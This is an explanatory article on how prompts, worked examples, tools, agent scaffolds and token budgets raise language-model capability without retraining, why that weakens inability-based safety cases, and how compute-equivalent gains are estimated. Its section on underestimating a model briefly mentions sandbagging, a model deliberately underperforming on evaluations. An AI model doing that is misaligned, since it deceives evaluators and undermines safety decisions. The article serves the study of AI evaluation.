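# How Much Prompts, Instructions, Tools and Scaffolds Raise AI Capability Without Retraining

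## What can be added to a finished model, and why it matters for safety claims

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set by training. Training first adjusts the weights little by little so that the model gets better at predicting huge amounts of text. Further rounds adjust them so that the model follows instructions, works through problems and refuses some requests. The developer then saves the weights and releases the model. However many people use it, the weights stay the same until someone trains it again.

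A model can fail a task in one set-up and succeed in another with identical weights, because the result also depends on the input text and on what the surrounding software does with the model's output. An enhancement is anything people add to a finished model to raise its performance. Many enhancements are cheap and leave the weights unchanged, so users, researchers and rival companies can build them without the developer's help, and they keep doing so for as long as the model is in use. This is mostly convenient, but it makes it harder for a developer to argue that a model is safe because it cannot do some dangerous thing.

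### One bug, from a bare question to an agent

A real software bug helps distinguish the different additions. SymPy is a free Python library for algebra whose kernS function turns a typed formula into a mathematical expression. A user reported that kernS crashed on the formula (2*x)/(x-1) because it read a variable named kern before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the report as an example of a well-posed repair task.

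Suppose someone pastes the bug report into a chat window and adds nothing else. The model answers once, with no copy of SymPy to consult, so it can rely only on what it learned in training about the library and this type of error. It may describe the right kind of fix, or it may invent the code around the bug, and nothing in this setup would reveal that the code was invented.

The easiest change to make is to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Without adding any facts about SymPy, the user can ask for a patch (an exact list of lines to remove and add) instead of general advice, and can ask the model to work out the cause step by step before writing any code. The second request, called chain-of-thought prompting, helps because the model can build the rest of its answer on the intermediate conclusions it has written down.

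The prompt can also include worked examples, such as two or three earlier bug reports, each followed by the patch that fixed it. This is usually called few-shot prompting, and a prompt without examples is called zero-shot. Examples show the format and the expected level of care more exactly than a description does. Written instructions add procedure and local knowledge. They might include steps such as reproducing the crash before editing, checking which other functions call kernS, and running the library's tests with a particular command. An experienced SymPy maintainer could write down in two pages much of what a newcomer learns slowly. A skill file packages such instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, for an agent to load when it gets a relevant task.

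So far the model has received only text that a person chose in advance. With a tool, software outside the model recognizes a request in the output, such as a search for the word "kern" or a command to run a file, carries it out, and returns the result as more text. With file search, the model gets the actual code of kernS. With a Python interpreter, it can run the failing formula, get the same error as the user, change the code and run it again. These tools provide facts that were in neither the weights nor the bug report, and they reveal mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

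The program that carries out those requests and assembles the next prompt is called the scaffold, or harness. The simplest scaffold is a loop: send the prompt, read the requested action in the reply, carry it out, append the result, and send everything again until the model's reply marks the task as finished or the allowance runs out. A model running in such a loop is an agent. A simple example is Terminus 2, the reference agent for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes it as a ReAct-style loop, which alternates reasoning with action. It sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open between steps. More elaborate scaffolds store notes outside the prompt, hand sub-tasks to further copies of the model, or use one copy to review a patch that another copy wrote. For the SymPy bug, if the first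 patch fixes the formula but breaks a neighboring function, the loop returns the failure as text and the model can write a second patch.

The last ingredient is the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write during the task. A small budget covers reading one function and writing one patch, while a large one lets the model trace every caller, run the full tests and discard two failed ideas. The user can also use the budget for ten separate attempts and submit the best.

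SWE-bench grades every patch the same way, however it was produced. The agent receives the issue text and the code but never the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair; here the key one checks that kernS returns 2*x/(x-1) for the offending formula. Others passed before and must still pass. The score therefore measures the whole system, of which the weights are only one part. SWE-bench's main leaderboard ranks complete systems, from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. A separate "Bash Only" board compares the models themselves.

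### Where fine-tuning begins

Fine-tuning is further training after the main training run, usually on far less data and often for a particular skill. Someone with access to the weights could, for example, train the model on ten thousand repaired Python bugs. Unlike the methods above, this changes the model's weights. An enhancement is weight-free if removing the prompt, tools and scaffold leaves exactly the model that the developer released.

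*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), the best-known survey of the field, covers both methods that change a model's weights and methods that don't. It uses the term "post-training enhancements" for five groups of methods: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. For many of these methods it estimates a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a score as much. Few-shot prompting, chain of thought and the agent scaffolds in the survey need no training. The data methods are fine-tuning by definition, and the tool methods also involve it. Two of the main examples, Toolformer and WebGPT, fine-tune a model to use a calculator or a web browser. An overall figure from the survey therefore doesn't isolate the gain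 from prompts and scaffolds. Since 2023, it has become common for developers to train tool use into general models before release, and a user can connect a browser to such a model without changing its weights.

Fine-tuning and weight-free methods may each bring out what a model could already do or add something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) gives reasons to think that further training, whether on demonstrations or by reward, may only make accessible behaviors more likely or may expand the set of behaviors the model can reach. Weight-free methods can also add abilities. For example, an agent that looks up a fact on the web has an ability that the bare weights lack. It is easy to check whether the weights changed, but harder to tell whether an ability was already there. That distinction often doesn't matter for safety, because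 someone can misuse the ability wherever it came from.

### What an inability claim covers

Developers increasingly justify releasing a model with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The simplest kind rests on inability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define this as the claim that the system is not capable of some harmful thing "even absent any safeguards". *Safety Cases* (2024) similarly requires the system to be too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system has the ability and relies on safeguards such as monitoring. Inability arguments are attractive because, if the claim is true, safety doesn't depend on safeguards that someone could get around.

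Evaluators cannot test the harmful act itself, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for it. For hacking, Goemans and colleagues propose capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must find a secret string hidden in a target system. The argument is that if the model cannot solve even these, it cannot help an amateur attack a power grid.

This argument has a gap even when the proxy tasks are good. The evaluator tests the model in one configuration, or a handful, each with a particular prompt, set of tools, scaffold and budget. Let s(c) be the model's score in configuration c, and let T be the level that evaluators judge dangerous. The test shows that s(c₀) < T for each configuration c₀ that the evaluator used. The inability claim requires s(c) < T for every configuration that anyone could build on the same weights while the model remains available, including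 those built after the test. Failures in the tested configurations therefore can't prove the claim, though a single success would refute it.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. That is literally true, since no one can try every configuration, but most inability claims worth making are narrower. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, tie the required testing to the effort a motivated bad actor would put in, and Goemans and colleagues likewise ask for less testing when the feared attacker is an amateur than when it is a state. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), matches the effort to the resources of the actors in each threat model and counts fine-tuning among the methods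 to try. On this reading, "the model cannot do it" means something like "these people, with these resources, could not get the model to do it during this period". Evidence can support that claim, but the claim is still imprecise, because Shah and colleagues concede that there is always some way to improve the score and so no natural point at which to stop trying.

The same mistake of generalizing from one configuration to all of them is common outside safety work. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a claim about what a model can do, if it omits how the testers set the model up, is only a claim about that set-up. They imagine a clinical study of a small model with a zero-shot prompt, no reasoning mode and no web search. The researchers write in the abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails". The measurement may be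 sound, but the conclusion omits the set-up. In a safety case, the same omission could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

How far into the future a safety claim must hold depends on how the model is released. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for new methods, retest the model and withdraw it. Once the weights are public, no one can recall them because anyone may have a copy, so Goemans and colleagues ask for more foresight before such a release.

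### Two ways to underestimate a model

An evaluator can go wrong by using methods weaker than those already available. In the SymPy case this would mean pasting the bug report into a chat window, recording a failure, and overlooking the agent programs with file search and a test runner that anyone could download that day. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it can reach, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would give. Goemans and colleagues call this failure "prosaic underelicitation", and their remedy is labor. Evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning on a separate set of practice tasks until avoidable failures stop and more effort brings little. They should also follow public leaderboards for methods they have missed, although some people with good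 methods have reasons to keep quiet about them. (Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, can also lower a score, but better prompts and tools may do nothing about it.)

The other error is failing to anticipate better methods. An evaluator may use every method known at the time of the test and still be wrong a year later because someone has found a better one. *Safety Cases* gives chain-of-thought prompting as an example of a discovery that substantially raised what existing models could do, and predicts more such discoveries. More careful testing cannot prevent this error, since the evaluator would have to use a method that nobody has yet invented. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the best enhancements available and still treating the result as a lower bound, with a safety margin between the measured score and the level judged dangerous.

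Written out, the total shortfall is a sum:

(best score later − measured score) = (best score today − measured score) + (best score later − best score today)

Work done now shrinks the first term on the right, but the second is a forecast. Evidence often doesn't separate the two. For example, when someone publishes a scaffold in March that raises the score of a model released in January, the comparison shows the size of the gain but not whether the scaffold contains a new idea or one that a competent tester should have tried in January. A developer ought to allow a wider margin if the idea is new, and to improve its testing if testers should have already tried it.

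### Benchmarks and units

Four benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, recur in the research on enhancements.

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which professional developers screened and which an agent must resolve so that hidden tests pass.
- GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), has 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but call for browsing, reading files or several steps of reasoning, each with one short answer.
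- Terminal-Bench 2.0, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it, has 89 command-line tasks, each with an instruction, an isolated computing environment, automatic tests and a reference solution.
- *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), has 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of academic subjects, with answers that a program can check.

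OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company has stopped reporting scores on that benchmark because some tests reject correct repairs and models have seen some of the solutions in training. These flaws distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between two set-ups of one model, which share the same exposure, but they affect both. Benchmarks also differ in the baselines they allow. A model can sit an academic exam without tools, so an exam can measure what tools add. On Terminal-Bench, a model cannot type a command without a scaffold, so the only possible comparison is between one scaffold and another.

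Studies of all four usually report a success rate, the share of tasks solved. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and 60 after someone adds a tool, its success rate has risen by 10 percentage points but by 20% relative to where it began, so the two units need to be kept distinct. If the same tool raises a stronger model's rate from 85% to 95%, the gain is again 10 points, but failures fall by two thirds, from 15 to 5, while the weaker model's failures fell by only a fifth, from 50 to 40.

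The logit puts such cases on a scale that does not compress gains near 0% and 100%. For a success rate p, it is ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The weaker model moves from 0 to about 0.41, while the stronger one moves from about 1.73 to 2.94, a gain of 1.21, which is roughly three times as large. The logit is infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so it can be used only when there is at least one success and one failure. Neither scale is the correct one, and someone who asks whether enhancements help strong models less than weak ones can get opposite answers from the same data depending on which scale they use.

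## Converting a higher score into an equivalent amount of training compute

Points and logits cannot be used to compare a 10-point gain on a mathematics exam with a 10-point gain on a reading test, because scores on one may be much harder to raise than scores on the other. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed converting each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to set a model's weights, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The choice made sense in 2023, when the most dependable way to get a better model was to train a larger one on more text.

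Training compute is also a useful unit for AI policy, because some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If a scaffold improves performance on some task as much as ten times more training compute would, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that uses the scaffold can do that task as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ that doesn't.

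### The definition in four steps

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an enhancement comes from the following procedure.

1. Measure the score p of a plain model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate C', the training compute that a plain model would need to score p*.
4. Divide: CEG = C'/C.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark with a basic prompt and 55% with a better one, and would need five times the training compute to reach 55% with the basic prompt. The better prompt then has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 on that benchmark. The gain from a prompt or tool may be much smaller on other benchmarks, since more training tends to help with most tasks while a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic.

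The definition assumes that the developer trained every model compute-optimally, splitting compute between model size and amount of text in the way that gives the best result. Step 3 is the hard one because hardly anyone trains an extra model just to find C'. Davidson and colleagues used scores that other researchers had published rather than running experiments. They mostly estimated each model's compute with a rule of thumb of about 6 FLOP per weight per training token. When a developer trains models of several sizes on the same number of tokens, the token counts cancel, so the ratio of compute equals the ratio of sizes.

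### A lower bound from two models

Published scores often include a small model with the enhancement (S) that beats a larger model without it (L). If plain models improve with compute, a plain model would need more training compute than L to match S. This amount is C', so C' > C(L), and therefore CEG > C(L)/C(S), which gives a lower bound on CEG without requiring an exact value for C'.

OpenAI trained all its GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the model with 6.7 billion weights (6.7B) outscored the 175B model when only the smaller model was given worked examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. The CEG is therefore above 175/6.7, or about 26. On two other tests, the 6.7B model with examples beat only the 13B model, which had one example on PhysicalQA and none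 on CoQA. The ratio there is 13/6.7, or about 2. The well-known figure of 26 is thus the highest of three results for one technique on one family of models.

For chain-of-thought prompting, the estimates come from Google's PaLM models, which were all trained on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. On two sets of grade-school math word problems, GSM8K and MAWPS, writing out its reasoning improved the 62B model more than scaling it to 540B did, which puts the CEG above 540/62, or about 9. On a toy task of joining letters from several words, chain of thought improved the 8B model more than scaling to 540B did, so the CEG there is above 67. Gains on most other tests were smaller. These bounds are coarse because PaLM came in only three sizes (8B, 62B and 540B), and comparing them can only give ratios of about 8, 9 or 67. A bound of 9 is as consistent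 with a true gain of 10 as with one of 50.

The survey's main example of an agent is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a scaffold that explores a branching tree of possible actions. It rates each branch using test results and the model's own judgment, and adds reflections on failed attempts to later prompts. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary few-shot prompting. OpenAI had not disclosed either model's training compute, but outside estimates were about 2×10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4, so the CEG is above 10 if those estimates are right. LATS used up to 80 times the computation of a single answer, because it tried 5 continuations at each of up to 8 levels and called the model twice for each, once to write and once to reflect (5 × 8 × 2 = 80).

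### A point estimate from a fitted line

When no small enhanced model beats a larger plain one, or when a bound is too loose, a fitted curve can supply C'. The simplest assumption is that a plain model's score rises by a fixed number of points, b, each time training compute grows tenfold:

P = a + b·log₁₀(C)

Setting P equal to p* and solving for C' gives

CEG = 10^((p* − p)/b)

Davidson and colleagues apply this to LATS on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. With plain prompting, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the training compute, so b = 15. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and action, scored 32, and LATS scored 71. That 39-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400.

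The paper calls its CEG estimate of 400 very uncertain because it fits a line to only two model sizes, while its own method calls for at least three. The same 39-point gain would give a CEG of about 90 if the true slope were 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute, and nearly 1,800 if it were 12. The baseline also already uses a simple scaffold, so 400 is the gain of an elaborate scaffold over a simple one. The paper's summary table leaves out this estimate and lists the bound of 10 instead.

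### The weight-free results

The table below includes only the survey's results for enhancements that do not change the model's weights. "Running cost" is the computation per answer relative to the same model without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Test | CEG | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE | above 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Few-shot prompting | PhysicalQA, CoQA | about 2 | 5 to 50 times |
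| Chain of thought | GSM8K, MAWPS | about 9 | up to 10 times |
| LATS agent | HumanEval | above 10 | about 80 times |
| LATS agent, compared with ReAct | HotpotQA | about 400, very uncertain | no estimate |
| Tree of Thoughts (a search over reasoning steps) | Game of 24 | no estimate | about 100 times |
| Parsel (splits a program into small functions) | APPS | no estimate | no estimate |
| A prompt that asks GPT-3 to follow instructions | Human preference | above 130 | no estimate |
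| 1,000 times as many samples from AlphaCode | Programming contests | above 100 | 1,000 times |

The last two rows come from the text of the survey, in a discussion of fine-tuned systems. AlphaCode had already been fine-tuned, but drawing a million candidate programs from it instead of a thousand didn't change its weights. A 300M model with a million candidates beat a 9B model with a thousand.

Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at a factor of 5 to 30 in training compute, but most of the results they base this on involve fine-tuning. These include Toolformer (above 20), WebGPT (above 13), a method that adds text retrieval to an already trained model (up to 43) and a trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions to a math problem (above 26). The largest gains, above 2,000 for the mathematics model Minerva and above 3,900 for InstructGPT, also depend on fine-tuning, which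 usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. The summary table has only three entries for prompts and agents, at 9, 10 and 26, which also fall within the typical range.

### Why the figures are rough

The main weakness of the CEG is that it can be high either because the enhancement added many points or because b, the slope of the fitted line, is small. A small b means that more training barely helps on that test. As b approaches zero, the CEG of even a modest gain grows without limit.

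Minerva is the extreme case. Google trained PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of carefully cleaned scientific text, then had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the fitted line gives a CEG of 1,200,000. Even starting from the smallest PaLM, at roughly 4×10²² FLOP, the equivalent plain model would need about 4.5×10²⁸ FLOP, more than 2,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. This result extends the line far beyond any PaLM model that Google trained, and a percentage score cannot keep rising in a straight line. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausible and report a bound of "above 2,000" in their main table.

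The same data allow a rough estimate of the CEG from majority voting alone, which doesn't change the model's weights. Dividing the CEG for fine-tuning plus voting by the CEG for fine-tuning alone gives the contribution of voting, provided both start from the same model. This is about 700 on MATH, about 36 on a set of university course problems, 2.4 on the science questions in a general knowledge test, and 1.2 on GSM8K. The estimated gain from one technique on one family of models therefore ranges from almost nothing to almost three orders of magnitude, depending on the test.

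Poorly trained baselines also inflate the estimates. Google trained its largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion weights, on 780 billion tokens. That is fewer than 1.5 tokens per weight, when about 20 is closer to the best use of compute. The model was therefore weaker than it should have been for its compute, which made it too easy for a small model with chain of thought to overtake it. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with 52B and 175B models from a newer family, whose developer had probably trained the larger model better. The CEG of chain of thought was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight question sets, and the median of those seven was 1.4, far below the earlier estimate of 9. Part of the drop occurred because these tests contain less arithmetic and symbol manipulation than the original ones.

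On the eighth set, of algebra word problems, chain of thought raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the formula gave 0.05, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute. Without chain of thought, the 175B model had scored below the 52B model, so the fitted line sloped downward and the formula converted a higher score into less compute.

Selection can also inflate these estimates. Researchers who introduce a method tend to report the benchmarks where it does best, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it makes the method look good. For each benchmark, Davidson and colleagues then kept the highest ratio among the eligible pairs of models. This is reasonable if the ratios are lower bounds on a single fixed quantity, but if the gain varies with model size, it selects the size at which the enhancement works best.

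The gain often differs between model sizes. Chain of thought helped large PaLM models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. This makes "the CEG" ambiguous, because the factor by which a plain model's training compute would have to grow for it to catch up no longer equals the factor by which an enhanced model's compute could shrink without lowering its score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number with a function of compute. The paper studies ways of training a model, not additions to a finished one, but its experiments show how much a CEG can vary. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to reach an easy target in text prediction and 29 times less to reach a harder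 one.

Finally, the measure is undefined when the plain model cannot attempt the task. A bare language model cannot mine ore in Minecraft or run a chemistry robot, however much extra training it gets, because it has no way to act, so C' does not exist. The measure therefore cannot be used for much of what people now use agents for, including the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead, as they did on HotpotQA, but the result then depends on which simple scaffold is the baseline.

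These problems mostly inflate the estimates, though a lower bound can understate a large gain. The survey shows that some low-compute additions beat a large increase in training compute on some tests, since a 6.7B model outscored a 175B one. It gives much weaker evidence that a prompt or scaffold is generally equivalent to using 10 times as much training compute.

### Gains in combination

The table's figures of 26 for worked examples, 9 for chain of thought and 10 for an agent can't be multiplied to give a combined gain of 2,340, even if each were exact. They come from different tests, and the methods overlap, so one method may already have fixed errors that another would fix. The chain-of-thought prompts in the PaLM experiments already consisted of worked examples, and LATS already has the model reason and reflect.

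Multiplying two gains is valid only under two conditions. The second enhancement must help a model that already has the first as much as it helps a plain one, and the first must be worth the same factor at the higher effective compute the second provides. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900, for example, is the product of a gain of 30 from training on human demonstrations and a gain of 130 from later training on human preferences. OpenAI measured the later gain on top of the earlier one, so overlap is not a problem. But the product is correct only if the factor of 30 also holds for a model with 130 times the compute, which nobody tested.

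Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns from combining enhancements but say they lack the data to check, because few papers report results for enhancements both separately and together. WebGPT has a CEG above 13 for learned browsing and above 220 when it also picks the best of several answers, but these numbers come from different question sets, so the difference between them may have nothing to do with combining the two enhancements. Six additions to a 1B AlphaCode model together raised its solve rate from 6.7% to 12.2%. Value conditioning, a change to fine-tuning, added 3.8 points, while the last addition, grouping candidate programs by their behavior, lowered the rate by 0.2 points. The researchers made the additions in one fixed order, so the results do not show what the last would have done alone.

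Gundlach and colleagues ran a controlled test on training methods, using very small models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined CEG of 21.7, but the measured CEG was 7.9, or about two thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. That ratio may not carry over to prompts and scaffolds, where the combined gain could even exceed the product of the separate ones. In the SymPy example, ten attempts at a repair are of little use without a way to tell good patches from bad ones, which a test runner provides. A safety claim about a combination therefore requires testing that combination.

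### What has changed since 2023

To calculate a CEG, a researcher needs several plain models whose training compute is known and whose scores reliably rise with that compute. Both conditions have become hard to meet with leading models.

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家, which reported a rare exception. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that this total includes the training that follows text prediction. The disclosure showed that outside guesses had been too high. But it gives only an upper limit for most of the models, so it can't be used to calculate how many times more compute one model used than another.

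Compute has also become a weaker predictor of capability. Developers now follow pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives figures for how well Anthropic's models predict text. According to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026), the successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equal at prediction but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The index results come from varying test set-ups, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain.

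Models with public weights provide similar evidence. In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how fast reasoning models improve when their underlying ability to predict text stays fixed. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores did overall (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). A good share of recent progress therefore came from later training and more computation per answer. This also makes it less clear what counts as a "plain" model in step 1. A model trained to reason at length writes a chain of thought without being prompted to, so part of what used to be an enhancement is now in the weights.

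Better pretraining methods also complicate the conversion. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, find that algorithmic efficiency has been improving somewhat faster than earlier work had estimated, so each year's models need less compute for the same result. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10²⁵ in 2026, though matching the newer model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶. If a scaffold lifts the 2025 model to the level of the 2026 one, the ratio of the compute actually spent gives a CEG of 3, while the definition, which holds the training method fixed, gives 10. Anyone who compares an older model in a new scaffold with a newer model without one has to choose between these answers,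 and outsiders can rarely calculate the second.

The survey's figures for prompts and scaffolds rest on GPT-3, PaLM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a more recent, informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements add a threefold gain in efficiency each year. That estimate covers synthetic training data as well as prompts, tools and scaffolds, so it does not show how much someone could gain with fixed weights. Applying either the old factors or this rate to a 2026 model without new measurements would be a mistake. Developers are best placed to take these measurements, since they hold the compute records and can run the same tests on their own models of several sizes.

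### Other units for the same gain

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no true interval scale. On such a scale, each extra unit would mean the same improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. If Lewis is right, the choice of unit depends on the question.

Measuring a gain in percentage points requires no model of how capability works. Percentage points also suit an inability claim when the dangerous level is defined as a success rate on the same tasks. For example, if a model scores 30% and the limit is 50%, the margin is 20 points. Logits are better for comparing gains that start from very different scores, although a one-logit gain on an easy test may not represent the same improvement as a one-logit gain on a hard test.

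Ho and colleagues offer a way to put different benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability θ, the benchmark's difficulty d and a slope a, in such a way that

logit(score) = a(θ − d)

They fit these quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Dividing the rise in logits from an enhancement by the benchmark's slope, *a*, gives the equivalent rise in capability. On their scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting is at 2.65, so one "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" is 1.05 units. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year. If a tool raises a model's success rate from 50% to 60%, a rise of 0.41 logits, on a benchmark with a slope of 2, it is worth about 0.2 units. That is about a fifth of the GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump, or between four and five months of progress at the frontier.

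Model generations are easier to picture than FLOP, and this method does not require anyone to disclose training compute. However, it assumes that a single number can describe a model, and the fit is off in places. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, so some of the apparent progress between generations may be due to better scaffolds. In that case, expressing a scaffold's gain in model generations partly compares it with gains from other scaffolds.

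*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform common safety standards. Kaplan points out that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning. It also does not reflect a scaffold, because adding one does not change how well the underlying model predicts text. Perplexity could help describe the starting model, but it cannot measure what an enhancement adds.

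Cost at equal accuracy includes the price of running the enhanced model, which the CEG omits. A tester fixes a success rate and compares what two set-ups spend to reach it. With LATS, GPT-3.5 needed about 80 times its usual computation to overtake GPT-4 on HumanEval, so GPT-4 was the better choice for anyone who could run it for less than 80 times the price of GPT-3.5. More training is often cheaper in the long run. If a developer increases model size and training text in equal proportion, ten times the training compute produces a model about 3.2 times as large (the square root of 10), which costs about 3.2 times as much per token to run. A business that answers millions of questions would prefer that to paying 80 times as much per answer. An attacker who needs only one success, and could never afford to train a frontier model, may be willing to pay 80 times the price of one cheap answer.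 The relevant figure for that attacker is the total cost of a successful attempt, which depends on the price of running the model. That price can fall after release while the weights stay the same.

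## Prompt wording and worked examples

A new prompt is the easiest enhancement to make, since it takes only some typing and adds a few tokens per answer. An exam question shows how it can raise a score. A marathon runner has pain on the right side during long runs, and a doctor finds that ribs 4 and 5 don't move properly when the runner breathes out. The model has to choose which of four muscles would help correct the problem.

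Without guidance, a model may write a paragraph about rib injuries when the grader expects a letter from A to D. One sentence about the format prevents that. Mentioning anatomy makes the model more likely to write about muscles and where they attach, which can bring up knowledge it would otherwise not have used. Asking for reasoning leads the model to write down that the pectoralis minor starts at ribs 3 to 5, which points to the answer. Placing solved questions before the new one can do all of this at once.

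### Medprompt

In 2023 the best published scores on medical exams came from models fine-tuned on medicine. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to beat them with GPT-4, a general model, by changing only how they prompted it. Their main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

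Their method, Medprompt, starts with a separate set of practice questions. GPT-4 answers each one and writes out its reasoning, and the software discards every question that GPT-4 gets wrong. When a test question arrives, the software finds the five practice questions closest to it in meaning and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning and answers. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins. The shuffling counters GPT-4's tendency to favor certain positions in the list. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives the MedQA score after each addition:

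| Set-up | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7% | |
| Add worked examples, picked at random | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Add written reasoning | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Pick the most similar examples instead | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| Add a vote over five shuffled runs | 90.2% | +1.8 |

The whole method added 8.5 points and cut errors nearly in half, from 18.3% to 9.8%. Prompting in the narrow sense accounts for 6.7 of those points, and the rest comes from the vote, which is extra computation per question. Nori and colleagues warn that the split between components is approximate, because the techniques overlap and adding them in another order would have credited each with a different amount. Using 20 examples and 11 runs per question raised the score only to 90.6%.

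Expert knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee a better prompt. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples used explanations it had written itself, and 83.8% when they used explanations clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2, Google's specialist medical model. GPT-4's explanations were longer and broke the problem into smaller steps, and they may also have suited the model better because it had written them.

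Medprompt also worked outside medicine. On eight further exams, in nursing and in fields such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, it raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over asking the question alone, compared with 7.1 points on the medical benchmarks. It needs a supply of solved questions of the same kind, which many real tasks lack.

### Why models trained to reason gain less

A year later, in *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave the same exams to o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Given only the question, it scored 96.0% on MedQA, well above GPT-4 with all of Medprompt. They then tried the old techniques on it one at a time. Five worked examples lowered its MedQA score, and across all the benchmarks, examples on average either made no difference or lowered scores. A more detailed description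 of the exam helped slightly, and voting over several runs still helped on every benchmark.

o1-preview got only 4% of MedQA answers wrong, and some of the benchmark's questions are mislabeled, so it had little room to improve. That could explain why a technique didn't raise the score, but not why examples lowered it.

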